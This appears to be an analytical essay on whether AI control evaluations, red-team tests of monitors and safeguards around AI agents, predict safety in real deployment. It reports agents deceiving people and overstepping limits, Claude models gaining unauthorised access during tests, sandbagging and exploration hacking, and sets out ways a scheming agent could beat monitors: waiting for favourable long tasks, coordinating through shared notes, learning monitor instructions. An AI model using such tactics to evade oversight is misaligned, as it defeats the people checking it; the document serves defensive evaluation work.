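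Outsiders who trick the agent or tamper with its training data can make A larger, because they supply a plan, and perhaps knowledge of the company's systems, that the model would never have produced alone. A control evaluation covers this case if the red team was free to give the model equally good plans and train it to carry them out. A test in which the model had to devise everything itself is much weaker evidence of safety against outsiders, though it may be a fair test of a schemer.

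Accidents also undermine the rule that a catch counts as a win. At the invented company, 1% of attacks succeeded and the safeguards caught 90%. If those odds stay the same for every attempt and the company suspends the agent after the first catch, an agent that attacks repeatedly has about a 1.1% chance, or 1 in 91, of succeeding before it is caught. If the agent instead keeps making an equally dangerous mistake, and the company records each catch as a minor fault and puts the agent back to work, the chance that at least one of 300 such mistakes causes the harm is about 95%.

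Whether the same ceiling applies to ordinary accidents therefore depends on what the company does after an alarm. It applies if the company reacts to a dangerous mistake as firmly as it would to an attack. Otherwise, the safeguards in real use are weaker than the ones in the test, even though the software is identical.

### Attacking under orders

The most serious objection is that the model may not try its hardest. In Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, Joshua Clymer describes a prisoner whose warden invites him to try to escape so that the warden can see how clever he is. A prisoner who hopes to escape one day has a strong reason to do badly, and a scheming model in a control evaluation is in much the same position.

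Clymer lists other reasons why a model might attack less well under orders. It may remain averse to causing harm even after its developers train it only to be helpful. It may also imitate how a person would follow the instruction when a less human approach would work better. He focuses on sandbagging because he expects arguments that rule it out to mostly rule out the rest. When he wrote, he thought models could barely reason like the prisoner. Recent models consider whether they are being tested so often that a company should no longer count on that limitation.

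The derivation cannot resolve this objection because it assumes that the risk of each policy is known. If the model performs an attack badly on purpose, the testers have measured a weaker policy than they intended. Training the model on the attack can reduce the problem, but whether the red team did enough of this needs a separate check.

But the ordered model does not have to attack the way a willing one would. Clymer describes the method as replacing the model testers do not trust with an adversary that is at least as dangerous. Only their success rates have to be comparable, so the substitute may be clumsier than a real schemer in some respects if it makes up for that in others. The red team can give it some advantages. Redwood Research points out that red team members have more time to think than a model at work, know more about the safeguards, and can learn from failed attempts. These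 advantages will shrink as models get better at planning without writing their plans down.

Whether a model deceives on orders or for its own reasons could also matter for safeguards that look inside the model. Some monitors examine internal activity for signs of deception, and that activity may differ between the two cases. A monitor might then catch the red team's model, which is following orders, and miss one that has its own reasons, although both send the same commands. Redwood therefore leaves such techniques out of control evaluations and relies only on what the model is able to do. Because motive still matters for these techniques, a reader who finds one among the tested safeguards should ask how well the others did without it.

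### The three premises

The arithmetic is beyond dispute, so any doubt about applying a test result to real use must concern one of the premises.

**The set A contains the policy that the real model would follow.** The red team has to consider the harms that matter to the company and, if they are a concern, the policies that outsiders or accidents would produce. It must not assume that the model is ignorant of something it could find out. This is the only premise for which motive still matters. Thinking about what an agent might want helps the red team find attacks it has missed, even though nobody needs to know how likely each motive is.

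**The environment E and the safeguards S match those in real use.** A control evaluation doesn't need a realistic motive, but it still stands in for real use, so it must match in whatever affects the success of an attack or the chance of catching it. *Protocol evaluations* describes the danger in a related kind of test, where non-experts or a small model take the place of expert supervisors. If the stand-ins are a poor analogy for the experts, the tested model may behave differently in real use even if it is not scheming. Looking realistic doesn't guarantee a good match. When Olmo and colleagues used self-critique to improve their simulated runs, the runs became harder to distinguish from ones on working computer systems, but the control measurements got worse. They also warn that a red team that searches long enough may find attacks that work only in the simulation.

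**The red team came close to the highest risk in A.** The testers see only the attacks the red team found. If its best attack succeeds 1% of the time and a better one in A would succeed 4% of the time, the ceiling on risk is 4%, before allowing for sampling error. Strictly, the red team's attacks only have to succeed at least as often as the real model's would, a condition called red-team competitiveness. This is a weaker requirement because the real model may also miss the best attack.

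In 2024, Redwood guessed that if a control evaluation directly estimated a chance of catastrophe below 1% for scheming models, the actual risk from such models would probably be 5% to 20%. The risk could be higher than estimated because the red team might have missed good attacks or the models might have hidden their abilities. If that guess is even roughly right, the invented company has more to fear from attacks its red team never managed to produce than from the three that succeeded.

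## Checking that the environment matches real use

Even a red team that finds the best possible attack can produce a misleading result if the obstacles in the test differ from those at the company. The two settings never match exactly, so somebody has to work out which differences matter.

### What "realistic" means

Redwood Research built BashArena, a collection of computer administration tasks, for control evaluations. It contains 637 legitimate tasks, such as backing up a database or repairing a security flaw, and four harmful ones that the red team's model tries to complete along the way. Redwood Research's *BashArena and Control Setting Design* says that for a test to be realistic, "the dynamics it produces should match the dynamics of risky future deployments". These dynamics are roughly which strategies work for attackers and which work for defenders, so safeguards that do well in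 a realistic test should also do well in real use.

A test can meet this standard and still look fake. Suppose the company in the test is called Example Ltd and all its files date from the same afternoon. These details make it obvious that the scene is a test, but they probably don't affect whether the monitor notices a deleted table. A test with a perfect copy of a real company's files would be much worse if the agent lacked an important permission that it has in real use. Cosmetic details matter only if they affect the safeguards, as they might if an obviously staged scene made a monitor more suspicious.

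For somebody with a particular system in mind, an environment is realistic if each attack has about the same chance of causing serious harm there as in real use. In the notation of the derivation:

R(a, E_test, S_test) ≈ R(a, E_use, S_use) for every policy a in A

A company that only wants an upper bound on its risk needs less than this. The highest risk in the test only has to be at least as high as the highest risk in real use, so it matters whether the test made attacks harder or easier. If it made them harder, the company can't safely rely on a result showing that the safeguards held. If too many attacks got through a test that made them easier, the result is uninformative, because the same attacks might not have worked at the company.

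Olmo and colleagues measured how badly a result can transfer from one environment to another. They ran 1,000 attacks in BashArena and used the results to predict how safe five monitors would make LinuxArena, another set of test environments, which stood in for the real deployment. The predictions were typically off by 10.1 percentage points. They then had a language model imitate LinuxArena's responses to the attacker's commands, using a record of honest work on the same task and a copy of the code. The typical error fell to 3.6 points, even though none of the attacker's commands were actually run.

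An error of 10 percentage points would turn the invented company's 1% into 11%. But LinuxArena is itself a test, so we can't learn from the experiment how large the error would be at a real company.

### Strategies that work only in the test

Both teams in a control evaluation are trying to win, so both will exploit any flaw in the environment that helps them. Redwood Research calls a strategy overpowered if it works much better in the test than it would in real use. Much of the work on BashArena was finding such strategies and removing the features that made them possible.

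The blue team can make three of the four harms impossible by simply cutting off the agent's internet access, and the agent's score on its legitimate work falls only from 59% to 55%. Most of the tasks involve the internet, but the score drops little because the agent gets partial credit for each check its work passes, and only a fraction of the checks depend on the internet. A company whose agent needs the internet to finish its work could not use this defense.

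The developers couldn't easily fix the flaw, so they prohibited the blue team from changing the agent's permissions while it works. This rule makes the contest fairer, but it also makes BashArena unsuitable for studying safeguards that grant and withdraw permissions from one task to the next, as Four Flynn imagines doing at Google. Readers of a published result should look for rules of this kind and compare them with what attackers and defenders could do at the readers' own companies.

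Bans also work better for isolated facts, which a model can easily pretend not to know, than for knowledge of which harms the test contains, which a team would find much harder to ignore. More capable models are more likely to find overpowered strategies that everybody else missed, so an environment that was good enough for last year's model may be a poor test of this year's.

Redwood's developers say they expect to learn qualitative lessons from BashArena, such as which strategies look promising. They chose to represent risky future deployments where better safeguards could make a difference, and left out both the easy and the hopeless cases. A percentage from BashArena is therefore not an estimate for any particular company.

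### Permissions and tools

If the agent can do more in real use than it could in the test, passing the test does not show that it is safe to deploy. For example, an agent without internet access in the test could not have sent customer data to an outside server, so the test is no evidence that the data would be safe once the agent is online. A failed test is also uninformative if the agent had permissions that it lacks in real use, at least for attacks that used those permissions.

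A test's written description is not enough to establish what permissions the model had. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests of hacking ability. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the models online. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought a model could have reached the internet, but later found that it had missed a group of transcripts that included one of the four incidents. A reader should ask whether anybody tried out the permissions, both in the test and in the real system.

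Tools in the test must also behave the same way as the real tools with the same names. Olmo and colleagues point out that small details of permissions and tool behaviour can decide whether an attack succeeds and what evidence it leaves. For example, if the real database records every deletion but the test version doesn't, malicious deletions are easier to hide in the test because the monitor has less evidence.

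Honest tasks should also use each permission about as often in the test as they do in real use. In an earlier Redwood test that Shlegeris describes in *Why it's hard to make settings for high-stakes control research*, the harm involved using the internet, but few of the legitimate tasks did. Defenders could do well by treating any internet use as suspicious. If a company's agent goes online for half of its tasks, that rule would raise more false alarms than reviewers could handle, so a pass that depended on it would not be reliable evidence of safety.

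### Length and variety of tasks

BashArena's tasks take about 50 rounds of tool use on average. Longer tasks usually help an attacker, because they offer more opportunities to attack and the monitor has to find the harmful steps among more ordinary work. Good results on short tasks are therefore weak evidence about long ones.

Longer tasks also raise the share of honest runs that a monitor wrongly flags. According to Redwood Research, a monitor that wrongly flags 0.08% of honest steps will flag about 4% of BashArena's honest runs at least once. If the tasks were ten times as long and the false alarms were independent, the same monitor would flag about a third of honest runs. A company that could not check that many would have to make the monitor less sensitive, and the monitor would then miss more attacks than it did in the test.

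Task variety matters because an attacker can choose when to attack. In LinuxArena, 25.5% of attacks succeeded overall, and Olmo and colleagues predicted 25.4% from their simulation. But success rates varied between combinations of a legitimate task and a harmful one, with a standard deviation of 35.5 percentage points. For a single combination, the simulation was typically off by 19.2 points. These errors largely cancelled out in the average, so the accurate overall prediction doesn't show that the simulation can predict the risk from an agent that waits for the most favourable task.

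Suppose that attacks succeed on 1% of the invented company's short tasks and 15% of its long ones, and that a tenth of its tasks are long. An agent that attacked at random would succeed in 2.4% of its attempts:

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 15% = 2.4%

An agent that waited for a long task would succeed 15% of the time, and with 1,000 long tasks a day, it would soon get one. The company should therefore look at the results for each kind of task separately and be most concerned about the worst. A test can also overstate the risk. If it consists entirely of unusually vulnerable tasks and real work contains none, a high success rate is weak evidence about real use.

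### What the attackers and defenders know

A pass is unsafe to rely on if the real agent could find out something that the red team didn't know. For example, the real agent may be able to open a file containing the monitor's instructions, which the red team never saw. If the red team knew more than the real agent could find out, a pass is more convincing but a failure is less informative.

An unrealistic advantage for defenders makes safeguards look more effective than they would be in real use, and it is easier to overlook than a mistake on the attackers' side. BashArena has only four harms, so a blue team could write a special rule against each. Redwood Research considers this unrealistic because a real company faces many possible disasters and has no complete list of them. The most cautious remedy is to have the blue team develop safeguards against some harms and test them on others it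 has not seen. Redwood's developers settled for avoiding hand-written rules that depend on the details of a harm, which they concede is hard to do perfectly.

A blue team that keeps adjusting its safeguards and rerunning the same test also gradually learns the test's definition of harm by accident. Shlegeris says this makes it hard to know whether new safeguards are actually better. A reader should ask how many times the blue team saw the results before the final run, and whether the monitor was looking for a particular harm that nobody will describe to it in real use.

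Even knowledge about the honest work can give defenders an unfair advantage. If the blue team had reliable automatic checks for each task, it could forbid the agent from running its own tests, removing one of the few occasions when running unusual code looks normal. Real agents mostly receive a plain-language description of the task, so BashArena hides the checks from both teams.

### The version of the safeguards

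The tested safeguards should be the ones the company uses, including the same monitor model, instructions and alarm threshold. If the company tested an expensive monitor and then installed a cheaper one, a passing result doesn't apply to the installed system. An earlier failure may also no longer apply if the company has strengthened the safeguards since the test. Comparing the tested and installed safeguards is simple on the first day of deployment, but later changes need their own procedure.

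How the safeguards can respond to an alarm matters as much as how well they detect attacks. Suppose the test used a monitor that blocks harmful steps, while the real one reads transcripts overnight. Both might detect the same 270 attacks, but in real use some of those attacks would already have caused harm by the time the monitor detected them.

### Whether the stand-in harm is a fair substitute

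A stand-in harm should be about as hard to cause as the disaster it represents. If it is harder, safety measures could pass the evaluation without being able to prevent the real disaster. A failure on an easier stand-in doesn't show whether the measures would prevent the real disaster.

Vague definitions of success tend to make the red team's task too easy. If the red team wins by adding "a security vulnerability" to a program, Shlegeris expects it to look for the weakest vulnerability that could count, because weak ones look less suspicious. The safeguards may then fail the evaluation because they miss flaws that no real attacker could use. Redwood's early control evaluations avoided this by defining success objectively.

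A very precise definition can cause the opposite problem. In an early version of one BashArena harm, a firewall counted as disabled only if the agent had used one of several listed methods, so defenders could watch for just those methods. Redwood Research concluded that a test should check for the effect, such as whether traffic now gets through. Defenders then have to prepare for all the ways an agent could cause that effect, as they would in a real company.

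BashArena also uses harms that should almost never happen by accident. When honest models attempted all 637 tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4.1 mini each triggered the firewall harm once, while fixing connection problems, and no other harm occurred. This matters because the test assumes that anyone who examines an attack will recognise it as one. That assumption is reasonable for an agent that steals secrets, but much less so for one that returns slightly wrong research results, which a reviewer could easily take for honest mistakes. Redwood's developers warn that the assumption does not hold in some very important cases.

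### The comparison for the invented company

Suppose that the invented company regards 3 successful attacks out of 300 as a pass and now wants to know whether to rely on it. It compares the test with its real system, with these results:

| Feature | A pass is unsafe if | A failure is uninformative if | What the invented company finds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Permissions and tools | the agent can do more at work than in the test | the agent can do less at work | The agent had no internet access in the test but downloads software at work. **Pass unsafe** |
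| Length of tasks | real tasks are longer | real tasks are shorter | Test tasks took about 40 steps, while a tenth of real ones take more than 400. **Pass unsafe** |
| Variety of tasks | real work includes tasks that are easier to attack | the test used unusually vulnerable tasks | Both cover the same billing and payroll programs. **Match** |
| Attackers' knowledge | the agent could learn something the red team did not know | the red team knew something the agent cannot learn | The red team read the monitor's instructions, which the agent cannot open. **Failure less informative** |
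| Defenders' knowledge | the defenders knew more in the test | the defenders know more at work | The monitor had a description of the stand-in harm in the test only. **Pass unsafe** |
| Version of the safeguards | the real safeguards are weaker | the real safeguards are stronger | The monitor, its settings and its power to block are the same. **Match** |
| Stand-in harm | it is harder to cause than the real harm | it is easier to cause | The dummy database had no backup, but the real one has a backup the agent cannot reach. **Failure less informative** |

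The company has found three reasons to think 1% is too low and two to think it is too high. It should not let them cancel out, because they concern different attacks. The backup protects against deletion but does not stop an agent from sending the customer database to somebody else.

The company could run the test again with internet access and longer tasks, and without telling the monitor what to look for. It could also change its real system to match the test. If the agent needs the internet only to download software, the company might give it a local copy of the approved packages and cut the connection. That may be cheaper than a new test, and it makes the old result more useful. Otherwise, the company should claim only that its safeguards held on short tasks without internet access, against a harm the monitor had been told to look for.

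### Features that nobody thought to compare

A table like this covers only the differences that somebody thought of. Cryptography has a well-known example of a feature that people left out.

A security proof in cryptography typically shows that anybody who could break a system could also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe is extremely hard. But the proof covers only attackers who have no more information than it assumes. For instance, it may assume that they can see encrypted messages but know nothing about the machine that produced them. *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems* (Kocher, 1996) showed that attackers could recover secret keys by measuring how long a machine took to compute with them.

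In a simple program of the kind Kocher analysed, the computer goes through the binary digits of the secret key and performs an extra multiplication wherever it finds a 1, so the total time depends on the key. An attacker who knows the messages can guess a digit, work out how long that step should have taken for each message, and subtract the result from the measured times. If the guess is right, the remaining times vary less. Kocher tried this on an ordinary 1990s computer with 250 measurements per guess, taking the digits two at a time. The right guess gave the smaller variation in 88.5% of 2,450 comparisons. The attacker can also detect and correct a wrong guess, because the calculated times for later steps won't fit the measurements.

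Kocher's attack shows how a proof can be correct and still fail to protect a real machine, since he succeeded without solving any of the hard mathematical problems. A control evaluation has the same weakness. Suppose the invented company tested one agent at a time, but in real use hundreds of copies share a folder of notes. Testing a single agent, however many times, would not reveal an attack that several copies carried out together through the folder.

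Many researchers studying adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a machine learning system go wrong, imagined unrealistic attackers. They tried to defend image classifiers against attackers who receive a random image and may change it only very slightly. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) complained in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that most of this work consisted of "toy games" unconnected to any specific security concern.

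Their best-known example is the stop sign. Researchers often motivated their work with an attacker who alters a sign almost invisibly so that self-driving cars fail to recognise it. But somebody who wants cars to crash at a junction doesn't need to be subtle. They can cover the sign with a bag or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Self-driving cars have to cope with missing signs anyway, because signs blow over in the wind. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers would have to make their changes undetectable, and found no compelling case.

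They recommend that researchers state what the attacker wants, knows and can do, and whether the attacker or the defender moves first. The order matters because defenders have a large advantage if they can study the attacks before they finalise their defence. In a control evaluation, this means checking whether the red team could still change its attacks after the blue team had finalised the safeguards. If it could not, a pass is unsafe to rely on, since a real agent could adapt to the safeguards it finds.

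If a defence fails against an attacker under unrealistic restrictions, it will also fail against one without them, because an attacker with more freedom can always copy one with less. But a defence that withstands the restricted attacker may still fail against the freer one. Suppose the invented company's red team could alter only the program named in each task, while the real agent can open any program. The three successful attacks would still show a real weakness, but the company would learn very little from the other 297 runs about attacks through other programs.

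### Assessing the real systems

Researchers can avoid much of this problem by examining the real systems instead of a copy. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tried this in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assesses the danger from the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and shared confidential information about how they used and monitored the models.

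METR organised the evidence under means, motive and opportunity. Means are the harmful actions the agents could take, motive is whether they might attempt them, and opportunity is whether an attempt could succeed despite the safeguards. A control evaluation assumes the motive and tests means and opportunity together. METR had to judge all three because it wanted to know how dangerous the agents were at that time.

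METR considered the risk of a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but not the means to make it highly robust. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that the agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company made shutting it down a high priority.

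The evidence on motive came largely from real incidents. Agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to look as if they had finished. METR knew of no agent taking an extreme step to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios, and it gave little weight to contrived demonstrations of misalignment. On opportunity, METR found that the companies' monitoring had caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality. Outside researchers who worked within Anthropic and later OpenAI also found new weaknesses in the monitoring there, according to METR's *Updates*.

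This approach has a big advantage over a purpose-built test because it uses the real permissions, tasks and monitors, so nobody has to argue that they resemble the real ones. In July 2025, Shlegeris saw little point in studying current deployments as a guide to future risk, because agents had so little autonomy and access to dangerous resources. That reason is weaker now, because by the spring of 2026, METR found agents doing significant engineering work at AI companies. Where progress was easy to check, they completed projects that would take human experts days or weeks.

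But METR's conclusions are judgements about what is plausible, and nobody can use them to work out how many attacks out of 300 would get past a given monitor. They also depend on what the companies were willing to reveal. The companies could not veto the final report, but each could have left the project without outsiders knowing, and each could remove confidential details about itself. METR says it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and acknowledges that it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability.

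The two methods work well together. Without running any attacks, a company can learn from its own records which permissions its agent uses, how long its tasks last and which monitor is actually running. It needs these facts about real use to make a comparison like the one in the table. The control evaluation supplies the success rates that an assessment like METR's lacks.

METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026, but no second report covering several companies seems to have appeared by early December. Its autumn reviews covered only Anthropic, and the reviewers' access varied greatly. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. They call their review "relatively lightweight", and Anthropic had the right to veto it. Reviewers with only such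 a report can check whether a company's argument makes sense, but not whether it describes its safeguards accurately.

Anthropic supplied extensive confidential data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published two weeks later. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The review covers how much AI speeds up AI research, so it does not check the safeguards, despite the better access.

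## Checking that the red team is strong enough

Even in a perfect copy of a company's systems, testers only learn how well the safeguards stop attacks that somebody thought to try. This has misled researchers before. Many papers at a 2018 machine learning conference proposed related defences for image classifiers. The defences looked good because nobody had yet attacked them hard enough. Within months, other researchers designed better attacks that completely defeated six of seven such defences and partly defeated the seventh. Google DeepMind cites the episode in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* to show why safety methods must be tested against strong attacks.

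### What competitiveness requires

A pass supports the argument for ignoring motives only if the red team was competitive. Let q be the success rate of the red team's best attack, and r the rate that the company's own agent would reach if it were misaligned. The red team is competitive if q ≥ r. Suppose the company will accept a success rate of up to 2%:

| | Pass (q is at most 2%) | Failure (q is above 2%) |
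| --- | --- | --- |
| Competitive red team (q ≥ r) | r is also at most 2% | r may be above or below 2% |
| Red team too weak (q < r) | r may be above or below 2% | r is also above 2% |

A company learns nothing from a pass against a weak red team, though it can trust a failure. When the red team is very strong, a failure is harder to interpret than a pass.

Nobody knows r, so it makes sense to err towards a strong team. A false pass puts a dangerous agent to work, which is worse than wasting money or keeping a useful agent idle after a false failure. But Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) warn in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* that tests which are too conservative risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies for no reason. Managers who see every system fail may also stop taking the tests seriously.

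The q in the table is the success rate of the best attack, and averaging over all the attacks can hide it. Suppose the invented company's 300 runs had consisted of ten plans with 30 runs each, and all three successes had come from the same plan. The average would still be 1%, but that plan would have succeeded 10% of the time, and a competent attacker would use it every time. Thirty runs are too few to estimate the plan's success rate reliably, so the company should run it many more times.

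### Planning an attack and carrying it out

An attack needs a good plan and a model that can carry it out. Control evaluations assume the good plan and measure whether the model can execute it. Shlegeris therefore suggests calling them "plan-conservative" in his Redwood Research essay on conservative assumptions.

Testers assume good planning mainly because it is so hard to measure. To measure a possible schemer's skill at something, they train it on many examples and then test it on new ones. If they train it too little, it can hide what it can do. If the examples are too similar, the training may teach the model a skill it lacked, and the testers will overestimate it.

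This method works well for measuring how well a model carries out a plan, because testers can produce many slightly different tasks. Planning itself is hard to measure this way. Defeating a set of safeguards may take only a few insights, and once the model has learned those in training, there may be none left to test it on. Shlegeris sees a similar problem in measuring how well copies of a model could coordinate, or how precisely a model could keep to a very low rate of attack, since training could easily teach it either skill.

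He also doubts that planning is the hard part. He thinks a very clever person who knows mathematics and game theory could often find a nearly optimal strategy against the safeguards he expects companies to use in less than an hour. If a model can do that much thinking unseen, a plan from the red team gives it little extra help. Training against scheming may even make good planners more likely, because it removes clumsy schemers more easily than competent ones.

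To check whether a low success rate reflects strong safeguards or an unskilled agent, a human expert can follow the red team's plan by hand on the invented company's tasks. If the expert gets past the safeguards 40% of the time and the agent only 1%, the agent's low rate is mainly due to its lack of skill, and the company may lose its protection when it installs the next model. If the expert also succeeds only 1% of the time, the safeguards are stopping the plan, and the evaluation result should hold for longer.

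A red team can also do too much of the model's work. If it writes the harmful code in advance and the agent only copies it, the test measures the red team's programming skill. Shlegeris describes a red team that finds weaknesses through heavy automated search and then teaches them to the model. He worries that this could make the attacks far better than we should expect from the model alone.

### Kerckhoffs's principle and its limits

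The red team's most generous advantage is knowledge of the safeguards, in keeping with Kerckhoffs's principle. Shlegeris quotes the computer scientist Steven Bellovin, who heard a blunter version from a former official at the US National Security Agency. The agency's standard assumption was that the first unit of any new device went straight to the Kremlin.

Shlegeris gives several reasons why an AI model may know a lot about the safeguards around it. Its training data may include news reports and published papers about them. The company may teach it internal facts so that it works better, much as employees at a technology company know how the software fits together. It may also notice some safeguards because they interfere with its work.

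These reasons are stronger now that agents do serious engineering work at AI companies. An agent that reviews an upgrade to the monitor that watches for scheming, as Gemini models did in one of Google DeepMind's tests, has to understand what the monitor does.

Still, the comparison with codes is imperfect, even apart from the company's greater control over what its models learn, because safeguards have no exact equivalent of a secret key. The closest equivalent is random selection. The red team may know that people review one task in fifty, but it should not know which one. If the testers reveal this, the attacks become far too easy and we can't learn anything about real use from the result.

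Safeguards also lack the margin of safety that a good code has. Publishing the code's design barely weakens it, because guessing the key remains hopeless, but a model that has read the monitor's instructions may do far better than one that has not. A company whose safeguards fail against a fully informed red team should therefore repeat the test with a red team that knows only what the agent could find out. If the safeguards now hold, the company is relying on secrecy, and it has to make sure that the agent never learns what was withheld from the second red team.

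### Whether people still plan better than the model

In early 2024, Redwood Research listed the red team's advantages in time, information and practice, all of which depended on the limits of models at that time.

The argument about time was that language models could do very little reasoning without writing it down. If a company monitors what they write, a schemer has to devise its plan in a single pass through its network, while the red team is a group of people with plenty of time and AI assistants. Redwood expected that companies could still limit hidden reasoning somewhat in later models.

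A company can no longer take those limits for granted, because agents now work on much longer projects and models are becoming harder to monitor, as UK AISI has warned. A red team can still plan for months, which is longer than an agent can plan unnoticed while working, but it should not assume that the agent's plan will be hasty.

The red team's information advantage depends on the agent's job. A coding agent that fixes billing programs probably knows less about the monitor than the red team does, but one that helps maintain the monitor may know at least as much.

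Of the red team's advantages over a deployed model, the chance to practice has held up best. A model that fails may get caught, and even if it doesn't, it may not remember the attempt. How much this protects a company depends on how the company runs the model. The model also gets practice if it keeps notes between tasks, sees which of its actions the monitor blocked, and goes straight back to work after every alarm.

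Better models also make better assistants for the red team, but the most capable assistant may be the model under suspicion. If that model is a schemer, it would withhold its best ideas. Training cannot easily elicit those ideas, because there are too few examples of good plans to train on. The red team can reduce the problem by also consulting another developer's model, which is less likely to share the suspected model's goals.

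In late 2026, a skilled and fully informed red team probably still plans better than the agents at most companies. No experiment has settled whether this is true, and it is least certain at AI companies whose agents help build the safeguards.

### Whether the model really tried

A good attack plan fails if the model deliberately carries it out badly. Open refusal, which UK AISI saw in its simulated safety research, is the easiest case to recognise, but testers who look only at the totals may count it as a failed attack.

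Suppose somebody reads the invented company's 300 transcripts and finds that in 60 of them the agent refused to attack or openly announced what it was doing. That leaves 240 serious attacks, so the success rate rises from 1% to 1.25% (3 ÷ 240). This small correction helps only if the agent was trying to succeed in the other 240.

Half-hearted role-play is harder to detect. A model told to play a saboteur may act like one in a film and drop hints that a real saboteur would avoid. The monitor then catches it easily, so the catch rate is misleadingly high. One way to check for this is to compare the model's attacks with its honest work. If it writes careful code in honest work but makes beginners' mistakes when it attacks, the red team has not yet drawn out its full ability.

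Sandbagging leaves the fewest traces. The usual remedy is to train the model on the attack, but how well this works depends heavily on the kind of training. In reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at a task, and training strengthens whatever did better than average. In a common version, the difference between each attempt's score and the average determines how the model changes. If one of eight attempts succeeds and scores 1 while the others score 0, the average is 1/8, so the successful attempt is 7/8 above it and each of the others is 1/8 below. If all eight attempts fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the scores.

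A model can keep reinforcement learning from bringing out an ability by never trying what would work. If it succeeds in only one attempt in 1,000, a group of eight attempts will contain a success less than 1% of the time. Researchers call this exploration hacking. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) showed in *Exploration Hacking* that it can succeed. They trained models to underperform on biosecurity and AI research tasks, then tried to restore the abilities with reinforcement learning. The models resisted, while still performing normally on related tasks.

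Supervised training doesn't depend on what the model chooses to try. It gives the model a worked example and pushes it to produce something similar. To resist, the model would have to withstand or manipulate the changes that training makes to it, which *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes as significantly more difficult. This is consistent with the results so far, in which worked examples quickly restored the hidden abilities of models trained by Jang and colleagues.

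Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, found something similar in a contest between two groups of researchers. One group prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and the other had to work out which. After up to 160 hours of work, the investigators had classified only one of the five correctly. With up to 80 more hours and permission to train the models, they got two right. But a single correct demonstration of the task restored both sandbagging models to full performance.

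The investigators did badly partly because the same training sometimes also improved the honest models. This is much less of a problem for a red team, which only needs the model's best performance and doesn't have to decide whether the model was sandbagging.

The demonstrations have to show the right task, however. When Taylor and colleagues trained the sandbagging models on tasks where they had not been holding back, the hidden abilities stayed hidden. Training the models not to refuse did not reveal them either. In an earlier experiment that Google DeepMind describes, examples of one task sometimes brought back abilities at others, but a red team would be unwise to count on that. It should train the model on the attack it intends to test.

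There are other reasons for caution. Taylor and colleagues trained their models to underperform unless a password appeared, and they warn that such models may be easier to restore than one that sandbags for its own reasons. Their tasks had clear right answers, unlike many attacks. Their demonstrations also came from a stronger model. A company testing the strongest model available has no stronger one to use, so people may have to write the demonstrations, and they may not know how to write good ones for the most difficult attacks.

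Researchers had to train the models in both studies to hold back, so the results do not show how likely a current model is to do so unprompted. Jang and colleagues studied this separately and found that leading models can reason explicitly about holding back when they know enough about their training. The models did so more often when they picked up this information from their surroundings than when it was in the prompt. The researchers think these models already reason well enough and mostly lack the inclination to act on that reasoning. Another round of training could change that inclination. A pass is therefore weak evidence for a model of late 2026 if it rests on written instructions alone, with no training on the attack.

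### Abilities that people do not have

Examples written by people contain only attacks that people can think of. A model's best attack might rely on an obscure detail of some program that nobody on the red team has ever needed, or on patterns across more code than any person could read, so none of the examples would contain it. Reinforcement learning could discover that attack, but only if the model were willing to try it.

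Redwood Research thought red teams could find good enough attacks for the first models able to substantially reduce the risks from later ones, but did not expect them to keep up with arbitrarily powerful models. Agents are now much closer to that first level than they were in early 2024, so the doubt about unfamiliar abilities, which is the hardest to remove by testing, has grown.

In fields where success is easy to check, a company can look for cases where the model solves problems in ways that experts cannot follow. If it finds any, the red team should assume that the model might attack in such ways too. The red team can partly account for such attacks by giving the model help that the blue team does not expect, such as advice from a specialist whose methods the blue team has never studied. If the safeguards stop only familiar kinds of attack, this help should expose the weakness.

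### A checklist for the red team

Clymer and colleagues set out conditions for a good red team in a related setting, where a hypothetical outsider with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 tries to get dangerous help from an AI assistant. The red teamers must be more competent, on average, than this outsider. That is an easier standard than matching a company's own agent, but most of the conditions apply in both settings.

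Under the plan from Clymer and colleagues, contractors receive a wage and a bonus for getting past the safeguards, while members of the public who take part earn money only if they succeed. Contractors should not own shares in the developer, because a successful attack may delay the product that makes the shares valuable. The developer also drops contractors who do much worse than the rest, so that nobody gets bored and stops looking. The developer should apply this last rule carefully, because the plan also calls for a varied team, and someone pursuing an unusual idea may have nothing to show for weeks.

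Independence matters because people who attack safeguards they built tend to overlook the same weaknesses they missed while building them. Google DeepMind therefore recommends that the red team be separate from the safeguard developers, either as another group inside the company or as outside partners. However, *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study of red teams for generative AI, found that companies often expect red teamers to propose fixes as well. Red teamers who have to supply fixes may be tempted to look for problems that are easy to fix.

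One interviewee in the study had instructions to invent new strategies instead of reusing old ones. That may be a sensible way to explore, but it would be a bad rule for a control evaluation, because a real agent can use an old attack that still works.

The blue team should also not tune the safeguards to the red team's attempts. Clymer and colleagues allow one exception, for routine updates that the real system would also receive. Any other training on those attempts may produce safeguards that stop those attacks and few others. The red team's success rate would then fall even though the system was hardly any safer.

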